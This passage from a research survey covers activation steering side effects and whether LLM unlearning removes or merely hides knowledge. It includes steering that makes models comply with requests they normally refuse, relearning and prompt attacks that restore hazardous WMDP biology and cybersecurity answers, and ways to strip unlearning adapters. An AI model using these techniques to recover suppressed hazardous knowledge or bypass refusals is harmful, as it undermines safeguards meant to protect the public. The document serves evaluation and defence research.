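| Choice of steered activation | Change in second number | Change in third number | Weighted damage |
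|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink both in proportion: (0.6, 0.48, 0.64) | −0.12 | −0.16 | 10 × 0.0144 + 0.0256 = 0.17 |
| Protect the second: (0.6, 0.6, 0.53) | 0 | −0.27 | 0.07 |

Both choices steer equally far, but the second does less than half the damage. The best possible choice is only slightly better, at about 0.066. If changes in every direction were equally damaging, shrinking both numbers in proportion would be optimal, and COAST would reduce to an existing method that rotates the activation straight toward the target.

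On Qwen2.5 14B, models with more collateral damage by this measure scored lower on all six of Nguyen and colleagues' benchmarks, with correlations stronger than −0.9. The researchers counted steering as successful when it made a model comply with a request it would normally refuse. At the same success rate, accuracy on general benchmarks was up to 20% higher with COAST than with simple addition. COAST added at most 4% overhead to running the model.

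These results suggest that much of the damage from ordinary steering is avoidable. But the weights depend on the sample of text. If few of the texts involve jailbreaks, the directions that matter for resisting jailbreaks could get little protection, and high benchmark scores would not reveal the loss. Nguyen and colleagues let a developer give chosen features extra weight, but the developer must know in advance which features to protect.

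### Forecasting side effects

To find out how common side effects are, Ong and colleagues measured 67 behaviors in Gemma-3 4B, Gemma-3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B. They steered each behavior at five strengths, had a language model rate all 67 behaviors in the output from 1 to 4, and fitted a line through the ratings. The slope measures how strongly steering one behavior affects another. They analyzed side effects only for the vectors that reliably changed the behavior they targeted, which numbered 47 to 52 in each model.

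Between a third and a half of all pairs showed a significant side effect, or 22 to 33 other behaviors per vector. The typical significant effect was modest, at 0.20 to 0.25 points on the rating scale, but random vectors changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points. A shift between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variation in the effects. Many apparently separate side effects may therefore be parts of this one change in style, although about half of the significant effects stayed largely the same after the researchers removed this pattern.

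Cosine similarity between vectors, the usual warning sign of side effects, explained at most 19% of the variation in them, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. Part of the reason is that cosine similarity is the same in either order, but side effects often depend on which of the two behaviors is steered. When they do, cosine similarity cannot predict both effects correctly. In Gemma-3 4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

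Ong and colleagues therefore built a forecast that treats the steered behavior and the affected one differently:

predicted effect of i on j = (W vᵢ) · rⱼ

Here vᵢ is the steering vector for behavior i. The matrix W estimates how a change at the steered layer looks a few layers later, and rⱼ is a probe that detects behavior j at that later layer. The researchers learned W and the probes from ordinary text, without any steering.

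Steering vectors that are orthogonal when added can still affect each other's traits, even in opposite directions, because later layers transform them. Suppose the vector and probe for thoroughness are both (1, 0), and those for disclosing uncertainty are both (0, 1). If the intervening layers turn (1, 0) into (1, 0.5) and (0, 1) into (−0.4, 1), steering toward thoroughness raises disclosure by 0.5, while steering toward disclosure lowers thoroughness by 0.4.

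For vectors whose side effects were not used to build the forecast, the predicted ranking of effects correlated with the measured ranking at 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosine similarity. Repeated measurements correlated at 0.83 to 0.91, so the forecast falls far short of the highest correlation the measurements allow. For the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, it correctly predicted whether the behavior would increase or decrease 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common outcome. That is accurate enough to help a developer decide what to test, but not to replace the tests. A simpler rule, ranking behaviors by how much they had changed under other vectors, was better at predicting the size of an effect.

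Ong and colleagues also found that a vector's cosine with the refusal direction did not predict its effect on refusal, which appears to contradict the audit. Both studies included Qwen2.5 7B, so the choice of models cannot fully explain the difference. The audit measured jailbreak success for a few traits, many with vectors that pointed clearly toward or away from refusal, which makes a strong correlation easier to find. Ong and colleagues tested many more behaviors and rated refusal on a mixture of prompts. Large overlap with the refusal direction is a reason for concern, though finding little overlap is weak evidence that a vector is safe.

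Overlap also affects how hard a developer has to steer. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) studied features found by sparse autoencoders, networks that decompose activations into a large set of directions, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature related to refusal, the paper measured the smallest steering strength that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Features similar in direction to many others tended to need less strength. The correlation was strongest in Gemma-2 9B, at −0.55, and weaker in Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

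Khan and colleagues suggest that the neighbors, which receive part of the push, help produce the same behavior. If so, the features that are easiest to steer may also be the least separable, because neighbors with different roles are pushed too. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, so this remains a prediction.

### Steering during training

In preventative steering, the developer adds an unwanted trait's vector while fine-tuning the model and removes it afterwards. Since the vector supplies the trait during training, the training examples put less pressure on the weights to produce it. The aim is to let the model learn a narrow lesson without the broader change in character seen in emergent misalignment.

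*Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, from the Anthropic Fellows Program, applies this to learning facts. Training a model to state facts it doesn't know may also teach it to state things it is unsure of. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on 1,000 facts about events after its original training data ended, which raised its accuracy on them from about 6% to 93% but also made it hallucinate more. They compared two ways of bringing hallucination back to its original level:

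| Method | Accuracy on the new facts | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| Steering after training | 37% | Substantially worse |
| Preventative steering | 79% | Largely unchanged |

Preventative steering still lost 14 percentage points of accuracy, but it separated the facts from the tendency to hallucinate clearly better than steering after training did. This may be because steering after training disturbs every answer the finished model gives, while preventative steering adds the vector only during training.

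A developer may not know whether a dataset will teach an unwanted trait, so the researchers also tried preventative steering on two harmless datasets, one of correct medical answers and one of the model's own generated text. Without steering, neither dataset made the model more malicious, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. With preventative steering, its sycophancy and hallucination scores fell from their original levels to about zero, and its MMLU score barely changed.

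Preventative steering also changed traits that the training data would have left alone, which is a side effect even if it looks like an improvement. Very low sycophancy could be harmful, as it was in the pruning experiments, where models that gave in to users less often also ignored reliable corrections. Neither MMLU nor a sycophancy score would detect this. A better test would check whether a model trained with preventative steering still changes a wrong answer when a trustworthy source contradicts it.

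## Unlearning: is the knowledge removed or hidden?

Steering leaves a model's knowledge in place, whereas developers usually use unlearning to remove it. The fifth premise is that unlearning removes the knowledge from the weights rather than just making it hard to reach. The loss functions of two standard methods, gradient difference and RMU, give some reason to doubt this, because a network could satisfy either one without losing any knowledge.

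### What the two loss functions require

Gradient difference trains the model to minimize

L = −L_forget + α × L_retain

Here L_forget and L_retain are the model's ordinary prediction losses on the forget set and the retain set, and α sets the weight of the retain loss. When α is zero, the method becomes gradient ascent.

The first term falls as the forget text becomes less likely. Suppose a model gives "1948" a probability of 0.9 as the year the World Health Organization began. Its loss on that token is −log 0.9, or about 0.1. If training lowers the probability to 0.001, the loss rises to 6.9. The last layer could do this alone by lowering the score for "1948" whenever the question is about the WHO, while earlier layers still compute the year. The term has no minimum, so training can keep lowering it long after the model has stopped giving the answer.

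The second term only preserves the model's ability to predict the retain text. A model that blocks its old answers on the forget set and changes nothing else does well on both terms.

RMU changes activations at a chosen layer instead of outputs. Averaged over the two sets, its loss is

L = ‖h(x_F) − cu‖² + α‖h(x_R) − h_old(x_R)‖²

where x_F is a forget text, x_R a retain text, h the activation in the model during training and h_old the activation in the original. The vector u is random and stays fixed throughout, and c sets its length. The first term pushes the activations for every forget text toward the same meaningless vector. The second holds the activations for retain texts where they were.

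Dang, Pham and colleagues, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, applied RMU at layer 7 of Zephyr-7B and changed the weights of only three layers. Those layers could satisfy both terms of the loss by detecting hazardous biology and overwriting the activations, which would leave whatever the other 29 layers hold unchanged.

They also worked out why the resulting model answers badly. Let g be the computation in the later layers and W the matrix that turns the final activation into a score for each possible next token. If RMU succeeds, the activation for a forget text is cu + ε, where ε is small, and so

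scores = W g(cu + ε) ≈ W g(cu) + W J ε

where J contains the derivatives of g at cu. The first part is the same for every hazardous question. Only the small second part depends on what the user asked, so the later layers have little to go on. The researchers predicted that the model would be less confident in its words, and they checked this on 3,260 WMDP questions by recording the top score for each generated token. The RMU model's top scores were generally lower than the original's. A larger c made WMDP accuracy fall faster but also did more damage to MMLU.

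The same argument explains why RMU resists some automated jailbreaks. These attacks search for a harmful prompt by following the gradient of the output with respect to the input, and that gradient is close to zero when every hazardous prompt leads to nearly the same activation. This resistance is evidence that the overwriting works, but it doesn't show whether the underlying knowledge has been removed.

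### Changing where RMU points

The target doesn't have to be random. *Beyond forgetting* (Dang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested a variant that moves each forget text's activation from its original value h_old to h_old + cv, where v can be a direction for a trait such as truthfulness. The table shows some of the results, in percent.

| Model | Vector v | WMDP accuracy | Behavior tested | Result |
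|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | Random | 54.4 → 25.6 | Choosing the true answer | 39.0 → 38.4 |
| Zephyr-7B | Truthfulness | 54.4 → 28.2 | Choosing the true answer | 39.0 → 44.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Random | 58.7 → 34.0 | Refusing harmless instructions | 3.8 → 4.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | Refusal | 58.7 → 31.8 | Refusing harmless instructions | 3.8 → 100.0 |

The last model refused every harmless instruction in the test, yet its MMLU score fell by only 1.3 points. Random vectors mostly had little effect, but in one case, when Mistral-7B had to label positive film reviews, unlearning with a random vector made 93% of its answers neither "positive" nor "negative".

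This variant is also a clear case of forgetting without removal. A model that met the target exactly would have its original activations plus a constant, and subtracting the constant would restore them. The variant still lowers WMDP scores, in Zephyr almost to the 25% expected from guessing. Dang and colleagues accept that their methods may only mask knowledge.

### What removal would mean

Deeb and Roger define removal with a thought experiment about two worlds that differ only in whether the WHO began in 1948 or 1949. A developer in each world trains a model and then makes it unlearn the date. If unlearning removed the date, nobody could tell from the weights which world a model came from. The weights might still differ by chance, but not in any way that depends on the year. Deeb and Roger set the same condition for the random birthdays, requiring zero mutual information between the weights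 and the correct year.

Mutual information is hard to calculate for billions of weights, but a successful guess puts a lower limit on it. If both years are equally likely beforehand and someone with access to the weights names the right one with probability p, the weights carry at least

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits about the answer. This is 0 when p is 0.5, about 0.53 when p is 0.9, and 1 when p is 1.

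It is also 1 when p is 0. A model that always answers 1949 reveals the date as fully as one that always answers 1948, because a user who knows it is always wrong can pick the other year. The first term of gradient difference pushes the model toward this result. Complete removal would leave the model guessing, so accuracy far below chance suggests that some knowledge remains. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that relearning tests usually bring back much of the forgotten knowledge, but that some models instead start systematically avoiding the subject, even when the prompt contains the relevant information.

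### Retraining on some facts and testing others

In 2024, Deeb and Roger turned the definition into a practical test:

1. Choose facts that the model knows and that don't help anyone guess each other. Knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help with the year Pac-Man came out.
2. Make the model unlearn all of them, using ordinary sentences.
3. Divide the facts at random into five parts and retrain the model on four of them, as multiple-choice questions.
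4. Test the model on the fifth part.
5. Retrain the original model in the same way, and divide the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth part by the original's. The result is the recovery rate.

Retraining the model on some of the unlearned facts can undo a general habit of answering such questions wrongly, but it cannot teach the held-out facts, because they don't follow from the others. If the model recovers the held-out facts, they must already have been in the weights. A simpler relearning test retrains the model on the same facts later used to test it, so it cannot show whether those facts were still in the weights or were learned again during retraining.

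As a check, they took a model that had never seen their random birthdays and retrained it on four fifths of them. Its best score on the remaining fifth was 31.2%, compared with 25% for guessing.

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, with 628 facts for retraining and 157 for testing. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on random wrong answers, each applied at a strength that reduced accuracy on retained knowledge by at most 5%. Three of the four datasets covered knowledge from pretraining: the years of 20th-century events, MMLU questions from subjects with little in common, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The recovery rate was at least 88% for every method on these three datasets.

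The recovery rate does not correct for guessing. If the original model scores 70%, a recovery rate of 88% means the unlearned model scores 61.6%. That is 81% of the way from chance to the original score, so most of the knowledge is still there after the correction.

The need to protect other knowledge doesn't explain why unlearning fails. On the dataset of years, Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on the knowledge meant to be kept had fallen to 25%. Retraining still recovered much of the supposedly removed knowledge.

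Results differed on the fourth dataset, a set of random birthdays that the researchers had to teach the model by fine-tuning before it could unlearn them. Recovery was again high after RMU, but it was below 35% after the other two methods. A model that knew nothing would score about 25% to 31%, so if the original model answered almost perfectly, a recovery rate below 35% is close to what complete removal would give. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, in ways that are easy to reverse. They tried only one such dataset, but the result suggests that benchmarks built on freshly taught facts can make unlearning look more thorough than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

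They also tested the method on knowledge they had deliberately hidden. They taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98%. Then they made it unlearn some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, which left the layers that had learned them untouched. Accuracy on those birthdays fell to 35%. Retraining raised that accuracy to 83%, so the method can detect hidden knowledge, at least in this artificial case.

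### Recovery or reteaching

Many relearning tests do not ensure that the facts used for retraining are independent of the facts tested. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed how much this can matter in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100 to 500 multiple-choice questions from TOFU, a popular benchmark about 200 invented authors, and the model then did significantly better on TOFU questions it had not seen. Phi-1.5 was released before TOFU existed, so it could not have had hidden knowledge of the invented authors. The improvement must have come from the fine-tuning, perhaps through accidental patterns in the questions.

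Image classifiers provide an even clearer control. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026) applies its own relearning method to classifiers retrained from scratch without one of ten classes. Their accuracy on the missing class rose from 0% to between 12% and 54%, depending on the class. These networks had never seen the class, but what they knew about other images probably made it easy to learn. An unlearned classifier that recovers to 40% may therefore have forgotten the class completely. To interpret its score, a researcher needs to know how a model that never saw the class responds to the same training.

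Reteaching doesn't explain some other results well. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues on a model that had unlearned WMDP's biology questions with RMU. Training it on five samples from the retain set raised its accuracy from 29.9% to 62.4%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Those harmless samples cannot contain the answers to hundreds of questions about dangerous biology. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also finds that models can recover forgotten content after training on data that doesn't include it, and attributes this largely to syntax. If familiar sentence structure is enough to recover an answer, the answer must still have been in the weights.

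Prompts can also carry information into a model. Feng and colleagues calculated that the answers behind a score of 55% on about 1,300 four-option questions amount to about 1,430 bits, while an optimized prompt of 100 tokens can hold about 1,500. They then built a prompt that raised a small model's accuracy on WMDP biology from 39.9% to 53.8%, although that model had not unlearned anything. To build the prompt, they used a copy of the model that had memorized the test. A prompt can therefore supply answers when the search for it has access to them. The search in the attack they were criticizing used fewer than ten questions, so it had much less opportunity to do this.

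### Why low recovery can mislead

A high recovery rate on independent facts is strong evidence that the knowledge was still there. Low recovery is harder to interpret. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, gave unlearned versions of Llama 3.1 8B the same small amount of retraining, on 50 documents from the WMDP forget set. They also measured how far unlearning had changed the model's sensitivity to its weights. For each weight i, they averaged the squared gradient of the loss over a body of text to get F_i, and then calculated

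change = ‖F_before − F_after‖ / ‖F_before‖

They did this for the forget text, for neighboring subjects that the model should keep, and for general text.

| Method | Change on forget text | Change on neighboring subjects | Change on general text | Accuracy recovered, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATU, RSV and Obliviate | At most 0.1% | At most 0.1% | 0.2–0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| RMU | 7.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 27.4 |
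| Adaptive RMU | 6.4% | 6.6% | 0.5% | 30.2 |
| Gradient difference | 2.8% | 4.7% | 11.4% | At most 1.2 |

Gradient difference wrecked the model, making its perplexity on general text about a hundred times higher than before, so its much better result than RMU's in the last column doesn't show that it is more robust. The models treated with ATU, RSV and Obliviate recovered nothing because they had hardly forgotten anything. In Deeb and Roger's experiments, where gradient difference had to preserve the model's other abilities, at least 88% of the accuracy came back.

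RMU and Adaptive RMU, a variant that adjusts c to the size of the original activations, had each lowered the model's WMDP accuracy by very roughly 30 points, so retraining restored most or all of the loss. Some of this recovery could be relearning, because the retraining documents came from the forget set. The models that had forgotten nothing gained less than a point from the same documents, which suggests that retraining added little knowledge. But those models may already have learned what the documents contain.

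The amount of retraining also matters. Ataee and Triantafillou used a single setting, and they note that a stronger attack would recover more from every model. Their results rank the methods at that setting but don't establish how robust any of them is, and the ranking might change with more training. Suppose one model recovers 10 points from 50 documents and 30 points from 500, while another recovers 15 and 16. The first looks more robust in the small test but much less robust in the large one. A good case for removal would have to show that the model relearns no faster than one that never had the knowledge, across a wide range of retraining amounts.

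A test can also fail because it uses the wrong kind of text. Feng and colleagues found that relearning usually takes fewer examples when the examples have the same format as the unlearning data, such as when both are multiple-choice questions. Deeb and Roger point out that retraining on some facts, as their own test does, might not uncover the others if the unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the network. Their test also doesn't work for skills such as programming, which can't be divided into independent facts.

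Some recent results are more encouraging. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that knowledge forgotten with its method, JensUn++, does not resurface when the model trains further on the retain set. This matters to a developer whose customers will fine-tune the model for harmless purposes. Training on the retain set is a milder test than retraining on part of the forget set, which a determined attacker would also try.

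### Tests that don't require retraining

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so researchers often rely on signs of removal that are easier to check. The simplest is how closely the model's answers match the original text. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes models that score well on such measures but still give the same sensitive information in different words.

Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, look for traces of knowledge that don't appear in a model's answers. They count unlearning as "true erasure" when the model rarely mentions the forgotten person and gives the name little probability early in its answers. By this standard, their method erased the knowledge in Mistral 7B and Llama 8B but only hid it in Llama 3B. However, their training objective directly penalizes probability on the person's name, so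 a model could learn to avoid the name and pass both checks while retaining every fact about the person.

In *The Geometry of Ignorance*, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026) test for knowledge using a model's activations instead of its outputs. They take a question about a concept, write a version without the identifying names, and subtract the activations for that version from those for the original. They expect the differences for many questions to point in similar directions if the model knows the concept and to scatter if it doesn't. In all ten models they tested, the differences were much more aligned for Harry Potter than for TOFU's invented authors.

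Knowledge may not be the only reason. The Harry Potter questions all concern one fictional world, while the TOFU questions concern unrelated authors, so the TOFU differences might scatter even in a model that knew every author. Teaching a model about the authors and measuring again would help settle this.

Peleg and colleagues also compared the measure with the results of attacks on 44 or 45 unlearned models. Attacks that put helpful examples in the prompt tended to recover less from models with more scatter, with a correlation of about −0.5. For other attacks, different versions of the measure worked better, and the direction of the relationship depended on the attack. They acknowledge that they have no perfect reference to check the measure against, because training a model without the concept would cost too much.

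### Old answers that survive an edit

Model editing raises the same question, since an edit can add a new answer without removing the old one. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to a plain question but returns to the old one when some text is added. They edited a model to name Donald Trump instead of Joe Biden as US president. The edited model completed "The President of the United States is" with Trump, but it answered Biden again when they put a question before the prompt asking whether Biden was the president.

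The table shows how often the old answer came back in Llama 3 8B after three kinds of added text. By the usual test, all four methods had succeeded on at least 94% of their edits.

| Method | Encyclopedia summary about the old answer | Old answer repeated | Question containing the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55% | 62% | 38% |
| MEMIT | 53% | 40% | 37% |
| PMET | 70% | 67% | 39% |
| AlphaEdit | 73% | 68% | 35% |

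These rates probably overstate how common the problem is, because the researchers built the test from cases where they had already seen it happen. The added text also contains the old answer, so the model may be copying it from the prompt rather than recalling it. Adding a third politician's name instead would help distinguish these explanations.

Xie and colleagues traced the old answer to certain attention heads in later layers. Switching off the most prominent ones in a model edited with ROME lowered the old answer's probability from 57% to 36%, while the new answer's rose only from 16% to 21%. They found a similar pattern in models that had supposedly unlearned a fact. This shows that the heads help bring back the old answer, but it doesn't show where that answer came from, because attention heads also copy words from a prompt. Guo and colleagues' experiments with edited facts about athletes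 are better evidence that old facts survive, because probes could still read an athlete's true sport from the model's early layers when the prompt didn't mention it.

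## Do relearning failures come from the methods or from the network?

Quick relearning has three possible explanations, and each predicts something different:

- *The methods are shallow.* They leave most of the old knowledge in the weights. A better method, applied to the same network, should slow relearning at little cost to other abilities.
- *The wanted abilities supply what relearning needs.* Someone who knows Spanish learns Portuguese quickly. A model that never had the unwanted knowledge should then learn it about as fast as an unlearned model does.
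- *One particular network mixes the two.* No method that starts from its weights will do well, but a new network with the same wanted abilities should relearn slowly. So should a network whose training kept the two apart, for example by gradient masking.

Only the last two would show inseparability, and the last would show it only for the network in question.

### Imitating a model that never learned

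In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested small models they had trained themselves. They trained one model, with 100 million parameters, on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They trained a second model, the "oracle", on only the English. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's output probabilities on text in both languages, until its outputs nearly matched the oracle's. They also trained a randomly initialized network to imitate the oracle in the same way.

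All three models now behaved almost identically. Lee and colleagues then retrained each one on Korean for 500 steps at ten different learning rates and recorded the best result an attacker could have reached at each step. The formerly bilingual model recovered its Korean much faster than the other two, which learned at about the same speed. The pattern was the same in 300-million-parameter models that had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division.

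The wanted abilities cannot explain this gap, because the oracle had them too and still learned slowly. The formerly bilingual model's advantage must come from something left in its weights. Many unlearning methods train on outputs, and the best result they could achieve is a perfect match with the oracle's outputs. The experiment shows that even a perfect match doesn't remove the knowledge.

A network with two weights shows how this can happen. One weight, s, is a store, the other, g, is an exit, and the network's answer is g × s. At first g is 1 and s is 5, so the answer is 5. A developer trains the network to answer 0 by gradient descent on half the squared error, with a step size of 0.04. The gradient for each weight is the error times the other weight, which is 25 for g and 5 for s. One step takes g to 0 and s to 4.8. The error is now zero, so training stops with the store almost intact.

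| Network | g | s | Answer | Answer after one step of retraining toward 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearned | 0 | 4.8 | 0 | 4.61 |
| Never trained on the answer | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.002 |

Some methods keep the old weights on purpose. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) freezes every original weight and trains only small added matrices, called adapters, which make up about 0.2% of the parameters of a seven-billion-parameter model. The method raises the model's uncertainty on the forget set up to a fixed limit and repairs damage to performance on the retain set before each forgetting step. After unlearning the Harry Potter books, the model no longer recited them, and it scored 0.638 on retained knowledge, the best result among the methods compared. But switching off the adapters restores the original model. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues present this as an advantage because a developer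 can easily undo a mistake. However, anyone who receives the original weights and the adapters separately can also undo the unlearning without retraining.

### Distilling into a new network

If the old weights are the problem, a developer can discard them through distillation, which trains a new model (the student) to imitate the old one (the teacher). Lee and colleagues applied ordinary unlearning to a model, then distilled it into a randomly initialized student using unlabeled training data. They tested three unlearning methods: gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains a model to spread its probability evenly over all possible next tokens on the forget set. With all three, the student relearned substantially more slowly than its teacher, and in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

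The student also copies its teacher's faults. In the arithmetic experiment, MaxEnt lowered accuracy on addition and subtraction from 87.5% to about 80%. RMU lowered it to about 62% and removed less of the ability to multiply and divide. The student of the RMU model was also the least resistant to relearning. The procedure takes a lot of compute, because the student needs as many training steps as the original model.

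UNDO (unlearn, noise, distill on outputs) is a cheaper version that damages the old weights instead of discarding them. After unlearning, it changes every weight according to

θ_new = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weight to replace, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.8 that draws a noise value of 0.5 becomes 0.32 + 0.03 = 0.35. The damaged model then learns to imitate the unlearned one until it regains 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or until it has seen the full training data once.

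A larger α made the models more resistant to relearning, but they needed more training to recover. At α = 0.6, repairing the language model took about 35% of the original training data, and repairing the arithmetic model took about 20%. At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant as retraining on filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the compute. It needed labels for 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering requires labels for all of it. The amount of noise mattered little, and just shrinking all the weights also worked.

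Results on a realistic model were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2 2B with the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity. It slowed relearning in every case, but MMLU accuracy fell by an average of 4.88%, and the overall trade-off was similar to that of other methods. Stronger settings were unusable:

| α | MMLU accuracy after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
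| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25%, the level of guessing |

They attribute this to too little repair. Their budget limited distillation to 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the two trillion Google used to train Gemma. A developer with the original data and far more compute might do much better, but nobody has shown this for a large model.

These experiments are strong evidence that keeping the wanted abilities doesn't by itself make a removed ability fast to relearn, at least for Korean alongside English or multiplication alongside addition. Virology may be harder to separate from the rest of biology. The experiments also don't show whether relearning failures come from shallow methods or from a network that mixes its abilities, because distillation replaces the network. Deciding between those explanations requires a better method that starts from the old weights and keeps most of them.

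### Changes that relearning reverses slowly

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, investigated why existing methods are so easy to reverse. They recorded the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B's MLPs on forget-set text and computed their principal components, the directions ranked by how much the outputs vary along them. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and thousands of minor ones accounted for the rest.

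They then measured each component's recovery ratio, which is the share of the change made by unlearning that retraining reverses. Unlearning mostly changed the dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of those changes. It reversed much less of the change along minor components. Their theory gives the approximate formula

recovery of component k ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ_k²T)

where σ_k² is the variance along the component, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. Suppose cT is 3. A component with variance 1 recovers 95% of its change, while one with variance 0.01 recovers only 3% and would need a hundred times as many steps to catch up.

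Intuitively, nearly every text uses the dominant directions, so retraining on some forgotten facts also restores these directions for the others. Minor components reflect what is specific to each text, and other texts carry little information about it. The derivation treats the network as linear for small changes and assumes that the attacker's data vary along the same directions as the forget set.

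Minor component unlearning (MCU) applies this idea. Before computing the unlearning loss, it subtracts the dominant part of each activation h:

h_minor = h − Σ (h · v_k)v_k

The directions v_k are the average activation and the top principal components. The main experiments use 8 to 32 directions. The loss then acts mainly on what remains. Xiao and colleagues added MCU to existing methods, including MLP Breaking, which trains MLP outputs to stop resembling their original values. They also combined MCU with CIR, an earlier technique that removes common directions from the weight updates. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a competing technique, is designed to find changes that keep working when the weights shift slightly.

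The table shows accuracy on held-out WMDP questions after Deeb and Roger's retraining test, with up to 100 passes over the other questions. NPO stands for negative preference optimization.

| Method | Cyber: unlearned → retrained | MMLU | Biology: unlearned → retrained | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 65.1% | 64.0% | 65.1% |
| NPO with SAM | 27.7% → 57.7% | 60.1% | 29.2% → 61.9% | 53.4% |
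| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 61.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 58.7% |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0% → 52.0% | 60.4% | 29.1% → 57.5% | 60.3% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 65.0% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 64.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 64.7% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 64.5% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and SAM | 26.2% → 28.5% | 65.3% | 25.9% → 31.4% | 64.9% |

After unlearning with NPO and SAM, retraining still restored all of the original accuracy on cybersecurity and almost all of it on biology. The best combinations kept accuracy close to the 25% expected from guessing and lowered MMLU scores by less than a point. Every row starts from the same network, so the network alone cannot explain the failures. This is the best evidence here that shallow methods are a large part of the cause.

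It is weaker evidence for MCU itself, because most of the improvement came from CIR. MCU alone helped by only one to four points on these questions, and SAM did better than MCU on cybersecurity when combined with CIR. The held-out sets are also small, with about 41 cybersecurity and 29 biology questions, so MCU's 3.3-point advantage on biology is about one question.

A more direct test supports the underlying account. Xiao and colleagues removed either the dominant directions or an equal number of middle-ranked or random ones. After retraining, accuracy on cybersecurity was 31.6% when the dominant directions had been removed, 36.9% when middle-ranked ones had been removed and 37.6% when random ones had been removed. The order was the same for biology, but the gaps were smaller.

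### A gentler push toward refusal

JensUn, from Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, resists relearning without targeting any particular part of the network. It trains the model to answer "No idea" on the forget set and to reproduce its original output probabilities on the retain set. For both, it measures the distance between two probability distributions P and Q with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

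JSD(P, Q) = ½KL(P, M) + ½KL(Q, M)

M is the average of P and Q, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which many other methods use directly. The choice between KL and JSD matters most at the start of training. If the model assigns probability q to a refusal word, the total gradient on its output scores is 2(1 − q) with KL and q(1 − q) log((1 + q)/q) with JSD. At q = 0.001, these are about 2 and 0.007. KL therefore changes the model a lot before the retain loss has anything to correct, while JSD starts with small changes, so the two losses can stay in balance.

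Singh and colleagues tested Llama 3.2 3B on 100 questions about five historical events, such as the Salem witch trials and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. They counted a question as answered correctly if the model gave the right answer to any of several rewordings, which makes this a strict test of unlearning. The original model scored 76%, and JensUn reduced this to zero. Accuracy on related events fell from 60.1% to 56.0%, and MMLU accuracy from 59.6% to 57.7%.

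The next table shows the results of unlearning for 400 steps, twice the usual number, and then fine-tuning the models on other facts. The win rate compares the models' answers to ordinary instructions with the original model's, so 0.5 means equal quality.

| Method | Known after unlearning | After training on unrelated facts | After training on the retain set | Win rate before retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
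| Gradient difference | 1% | 48% | 53% | 0.15 |
| KL divergence | 2% | 43% | 51% | 0.38 |
| RMU | 11% | 14% | 23% | 0.36 |
| JensUn | 1% | 3% | 3% | 0.53 |

With the usual 200 unlearning steps, JensUn's score rose to 23% after training on the retain set, so the additional unlearning made a large difference. NPO with SAM failed again. Its score rose from 15% to 58%, and its win rate was only 0.1. Singh and colleagues say they could not get that method to work on their data, so better tuning might help. But a separate group found that it also failed on WMDP, which makes poor tuning a less likely explanation.

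In a harder test, the attacker had the forgotten questions and answers for two of the five events. Singh and colleagues retrained the JensUn model on these and tested it on the other three events. It correctly answered 3 of 60 held-out questions after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. If the original model knew those three events as well as the full set, it would have answered about 46. When they retrained a model on 10 of the 20 Salem questions, it recovered only one of the other 10.

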